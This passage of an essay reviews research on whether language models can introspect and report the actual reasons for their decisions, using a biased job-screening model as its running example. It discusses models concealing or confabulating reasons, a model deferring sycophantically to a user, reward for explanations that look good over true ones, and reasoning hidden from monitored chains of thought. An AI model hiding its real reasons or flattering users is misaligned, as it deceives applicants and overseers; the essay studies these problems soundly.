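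However, confabulation also requires sincerity, and nobody knows whether a language model can be sincere. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) avoids a similar problem by applying words such as "grounded" to a model's explanations based on what researchers can measure, without claiming that the model has inner experience. In his experiments on making computer programs run faster, models often chose changes that worked but gave the wrong reason why they worked. "Confabulation" can be used in the same limited way, to mean a false account of a model's own processing where there is no evidence of an aim to deceive. The word would not fit a model that had learned to conceal its reasons because concealment earned reward, but the text of an explanation alone may not show whether a model is confabulating or concealing.

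## Whether an AI system can learn to report its actual reasons

Most tests so far have looked at models with no special training in explaining themselves. Lawmakers can reasonably demand a model's actual reasons if training can teach it to report them. Otherwise, the demand would amount to banning language models from any decision that needs explaining.

A model could report its reasons accurately without introspecting, just as the manager could look back over his rejections and notice that one accent kept recurring. That would be enough for the applicant, but people also want to rely on a model's reports when nobody can check them. How the model produces them then matters, because a report that depends on the process it describes should stay accurate when that process changes, while a memorised one will not.

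### Predicting its own answers

Nisbett and Wilson held that an explanation is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran the first broad test of this kind on language models. (A 2022 study had compared models only on predicting which questions they would get right.) By their definition, a model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with the same training data does not.

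Researchers asked models to predict facts about their own behaviour, such as the second character of their answer to a prompt, or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. At first they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, on thousands of facts about its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new sets of prompts, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time, although GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o.

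In another experiment, researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on a different model's answers, without telling it anything about itself. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had just memorised facts about itself, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour better.

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models internally work out the answer they would give, then identify the property they were asked about. A screening model could predict this way that it would reject an applicant without having access to its reasons. The method would explain why the models failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the name of a story's main character.

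The result most relevant to reasons was negative. The researchers trained Llama and GPT-4o to predict whether a prompt such as "Are you sure?" would make Llama change its answer. Knowing what would sway a decision is close to knowing the actual reasons for it. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, so Llama showed no advantage in predicting its own behaviour.

Siyuan Song and colleagues, in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), object that a model may predict itself best without special access to itself, because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. When they asked models which sentences were grammatical, this resemblance largely explained any advantage a model had in describing its own knowledge.

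### Giving a model known preferences

Adam Morris, who led the study of how well people know what they weighed in choosing homes and films, also worked on a version for language models, *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). Researchers can set how much weight a model gives each factor, whereas they have to estimate a person's weights from that person's choices.

The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each facing a different kind of choice. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Every option had five attributes, and they gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. If Macbeth's weight was −60 for floor area and 80 for ceiling height, he would tend to choose small condos with high ceilings. The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, but never showed the models the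 weights.

The models learned to choose as the characters would. The weights fitted to their new choices correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones. The researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, using separate conversations so that the models couldn't look back at their choices. Their stated weights correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with the fitted ones. Common sense doesn't explain this correlation, because the weights were random and the original models' answers correlated only 0.10 and −0.01 with them.

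Next, the researchers trained the models to report weights by showing them the correct answers for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on 100 new characters facing new kinds of choice, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The researchers had not given the models preferences for these characters, so the models had to rely on what they had learned before the experiment.

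| Model | Taught preferences, before report training | After | Existing preferences, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The figures are correlations between the stated weights and those fitted to the model's choices. The gain on existing preferences matters more, because it shows that the models learned to do more than repeat weights that researchers had given them. The trained models came close to the 0.80 that people reached in one of the experiments with homes, but the comparison favours the models, since the people had not practised with the correct answers.

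As in the human study, the questions listed every attribute that could matter. A model that does well on such questions might still not mention an applicant's name if the employer simply asked why it had rejected her. Plunkett and colleagues also don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to choose small condos may have taught it to describe itself as liking small condos, without any introspection. Another model might also be just as good at guessing the trained preferences, such as Jean Valjean's taste in cereal.

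### Whether the report and the decision share a cause

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for evidence of how such reports arise. They repeated the experiment with the Qwen3 models, which anyone can download, but trained them only to choose. Early in training, the largest model's choices correlated 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to report its preferences without being trained to, but long after it had learned to act on them. The smaller models learned to choose well but never learned to report accurately.

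A network passes each token through a stack of layers, and the largest Qwen3 model in the study has 64. The researchers removed what the training had added, layer by layer, and found that the preferences were stored five or six layers earlier in the version that reported well. They suggest that the part of the network that puts things into words can use a preference only if it is stored early enough. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report accurately, and its reports improved markedly. The failure to report accurately is a little like that of P.S., the split-brain patient whose speaking hemisphere could not access the reason for his choice.

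They then tested whether a model's choice and its report depend on the same parts of the network. They estimated how much each part contributed to each task, and compared the two lists using

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a lists the contributions to the choice and b those to the report. Suppose that three parts contribute 3, 1 and 0 to the choice. If they contribute 3, 0 and 1 to the report, the similarity is 9/10, or 0.9. If they contribute 0, 1 and 3, it is only 0.1. Across 32 pairs of models, the average was 0.34 for those whose reports were accurate and 0.08 for those whose reports were not.

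This test doesn't require anyone to read the reports, so it might one day help with claims that nobody can check. At present it can't show whether an individual model is reporting its actual reasons, because the scores of the two groups overlap. Some models reported accurately but scored low. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these may be "correct confabulators", which produce the right account through a process unconnected with the decision. Bortolotti's definition of confabulation allows for the same thing in people.

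### Inserting a concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published in October 2025) describes experiments that tested whether a model could notice changes to its internal activity. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activity just before it responded to "Tell me about dust", then subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey told the model that a researcher might insert a "thought" into its activity, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern while it answered. A response counted as a success only if the model reported an inserted thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the word correctly.

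Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best, and Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time under the best conditions. In 100 trials with no inserted thought, none of the publicly released versions of Claude reported one. The inserted patterns didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain its reports.

Failures were much more common than successes. In one trial where the inserted word was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm". It also did much worse when it wasn't told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the inserted word. An applicant who asks the model why she was rejected can't tell it which influence to look for either.

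Lindsey's experiment, which added words to Claude's responses, shows both introspection and confabulation. Inserting the activity pattern for "bread" made Claude more likely to accept the word as its own only if Lindsey inserted it into the activity from before the word appeared. Claude therefore used its earlier activity to judge whether a word was its own, but the reasons it invented for accepted words seem to have depended on what sounded likely. It stated one plausible reason with confidence, but it offered a reason for "bread" and then backed away from it as too strange.

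The two abilities also seem to rely on different mechanisms. The model was best at noticing an inserted thought when Lindsey changed a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. Whether it disowned a word depended on a layer just over halfway through, and changing the later layer had little effect. A model that reports one kind of internal fact well may therefore be unreliable about another.

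### What the models may be detecting

At least five other groups studied Lindsey's question within months, according to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026). Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reproduced the effect in large models that anyone can download. The models could often tell that something was wrong but couldn't say what, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Wheatley and Haidt's hypnotised subjects did something similar when they felt disgust at Dan and had to find a reason for it.

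Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models specifically detect changes to their internal activity. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain subject, but they didn't directly alter its internal activity. Two of the models that had reproduced Lindsey's result often called this an inserted thought. Even when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an inserted thought. The models may just react to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, so those models might do better.

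Other apparent successes turned out not to need inside knowledge. In one line of research, models learned to predict labels derived from their own activity, but Singh and colleagues found that a simple program could predict the labels equally well from the input alone. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that could infer from a sentence it had written how much randomness its settings allowed, but another model could infer this from the same sentence. Both cases resemble Nisbett and Bellows's study, in which outside observers matched the people who had read the file.

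Some results are more favourable. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) asked models to identify where in a text researchers had altered their activity. The text itself gave no clue, and the study concludes that the network processes information about its internal state before it answers. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) found that leading models have information about their own tendencies that outsiders lack, though it doesn't transfer easily between tasks. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence mixed, which seems right.

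Singh and colleagues also require more than the applicant needs. In their view, a model introspects in the strong sense only if it represents its own states as such. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number gets too high would not qualify, however reliable it was. But an equally crude program would serve the applicant well if it reliably reported when her name had counted against her. Lederman and Mahowald's finding is a bigger problem for her, because learning that something odd influenced the decision doesn't help her if the model then guesses what it was.

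### Training a model to report what swayed it

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, came closer to training a model to give actual reasons. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint, then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be. The copy was fully right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same task and 8.9% for Qwen3-8B without the training. The untrained model seldom predicted that the hint had made any difference.

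This result is more encouraging than Binder's result about "Are you sure?", where the outsider did as well as the model itself. The two studies used different models and kinds of influence, so it isn't clear which result is typical.

Resemblance to the model being explained may help more than any inner view of oneself. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained models to describe what sets off particular patterns of activity in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3 8B, a close relative, did as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself, scoring 77.0 out of 100 against 76.2. This fits Song's objection. In Morris's study of people, by contrast, observers who resembled the chooser in age and background did no better than other observers.

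An employer wouldn't need to care which explanation is correct. The developer could leave the screening model unchanged and train a copy of it, or a closely related model, to explain its decisions. This would be a post hoc explanation tool, but one trained on what actually changes the screening model's decisions.

The harder problem is that Li and colleagues could produce the training examples only because they knew which hint to remove. An employer that already suspects names matter can change the name and see what happens, without the model's report. Self-reports are most useful when they reveal an influence nobody has thought to test, so training has to carry over to new kinds of influence.

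Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested how far it does. Their method trains the chain of thought itself:

1. A model answers a question with a misleading or helpful cue, such as the user's own opinion, and writes out its reasoning.
2. It answers the same question without the cue.
3. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts the answer the first model gave without the cue.
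4. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to admit the cue's influence, and the researchers train it on rewritten versions that lead to a correct prediction.

On a set of logic questions, the second model detected only 12% of the cases in which a cue changed the answer before training. After training it detected 87%, and it wrongly flagged a cue in fewer than 3% of the others. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last of her husband's doughnuts and says she thinks it wasn't. The trained model still gives in to her, but a reader can see this because it first argues that it was wrong and then states that it will adjust its answer to agree with her.

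The training also worked for cues the model had not seen before and for other sets of questions, but it carried over less well to other kinds of influence. A combined score for catching real influences and avoiding false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. When Hase and Potts trained on ordinary variations of a question, with no planted cue, predictions improved by only about 2 percentage points. They saw no transfer between the two kinds of training. A model that has learned to report deferring to users might therefore still not report that it marked an applicant down because of her name.

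### Rewarding explanations for looking good

Whether training teaches a model to report its actual reasons depends on what is rewarded. Suppose a model rejects an applicant because of her name and writes two candidate explanations, one citing her limited experience and one citing her name. The explanation citing her name earns more reward if the test is whether a second model can use it to predict the decision under a different name, but the one citing her experience earns more if the test is whether a human reader finds it sensible and inoffensive.

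Developers have reasons to use the second kind of reward, even if they don't mean to encourage false explanations. They routinely train models on what people prefer, and people may prefer a fluent account to an accurate one. The people who watched the robots playing *Frogger*, for example, favoured explanations that nobody had checked against the program's decisions. Accurate explanations can also be unwelcome, since few employers would be pleased to read that their software had rejected somebody because of her name.

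Plunkett and colleagues note that many researchers consider it unsafe to train the most advanced models directly on their chains of thought, because this could encourage deception. They propose training models to describe their internal processes accurately instead, and expect this to improve the chain of thought too. Hase and Potts did train on the chain of thought, but rewarded it for predicting behaviour, which is less dangerous than rewarding it for looking good. The safety of their method still depends on which cues they test, because a model could learn to report those and omit the rest.

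A model can also become easier to predict by changing its answers while keeping its explanations the same. The improvement came from this on two of the four sets of questions that Hase and Potts varied without cues. Li and colleagues suggest that developers could deliberately train models to behave as their explanations describe, which would make the regulative effect permanent. A model that screens job applicants and always cites experience would learn to decide on experience. This would be better for the applicant than an honest admission of bias, provided that the explanation describes a fair rule.

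### Reasoning outside the text

Some designs would leave less reasoning in the text to begin with. In an ordinary language model, each token passes through the stack of layers once. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a written token, so a calculation with more steps than there are layers has to go partly through the text. A model with recurrent depth runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes each token. If a model with 64 layers ran the middle 40 of them five times, each token would get

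24 + (5 × 40) = 224

steps instead of 64. The model could then do much more of its reasoning without writing any of it down. OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth, according to accounts from September 2026.

This would weaken one of the more reassuring findings about chains of thought. When Google's Gemini models used complicated hints, they wrote out the calculation, apparently because they couldn't do it any other way. A model with enough recurrent depth might do the same calculation without writing it out. Recurrent depth would make less difference to a simple bias, since an ordinary model can already react to a foreign name without writing anything about it.

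In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that developers shouldn't give up the ability to scrutinise their systems for greater capability. Recurrent depth makes self-reports and internal tests more important, because the written reasoning would reveal less. Atkinson and colleagues' test doesn't depend on written reasoning, but they tried it only on ordinary networks, in which each layer runs once.

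### A result that would settle the question

The most informative experiment would combine the strengths of these studies. Researchers would make many copies of a hiring model and use example decisions to train a secret penalty into most of them. Each penalty would apply to a randomly chosen detail, such as a hobby, a typeface or a type of name, so that nobody could guess it from common sense. The researchers would teach the copies to report some of these penalties, then test them on very different ones by asking only why each copy had rejected an applicant, without listing possible reasons. An unrelated model would see the same files and decisions, receive the same training and try to name the penalty too. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) suggests a similar comparison with an outside model for its own method, which trains models to report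 signals inside their networks.

Finally, the researchers would switch off the penalty inside the network and ask again. If the copies usually named the right penalty, did so much more often than the outsider, rarely named one that wasn't there, and stopped naming it once it was switched off, they would have learned to report their actual reasons by introspection. If the outsider did equally well, the reports could still satisfy the law but would not be evidence of introspection. If the copies could report only the kinds of penalty they had practised on, an employer would still have to anticipate every possible bias.

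Before the test, some of the copies should also be trained with rewards for giving respectable explanations. Companies are likely to train models that way, and a method that works only on models without this training would fail where an applicant most needs it.
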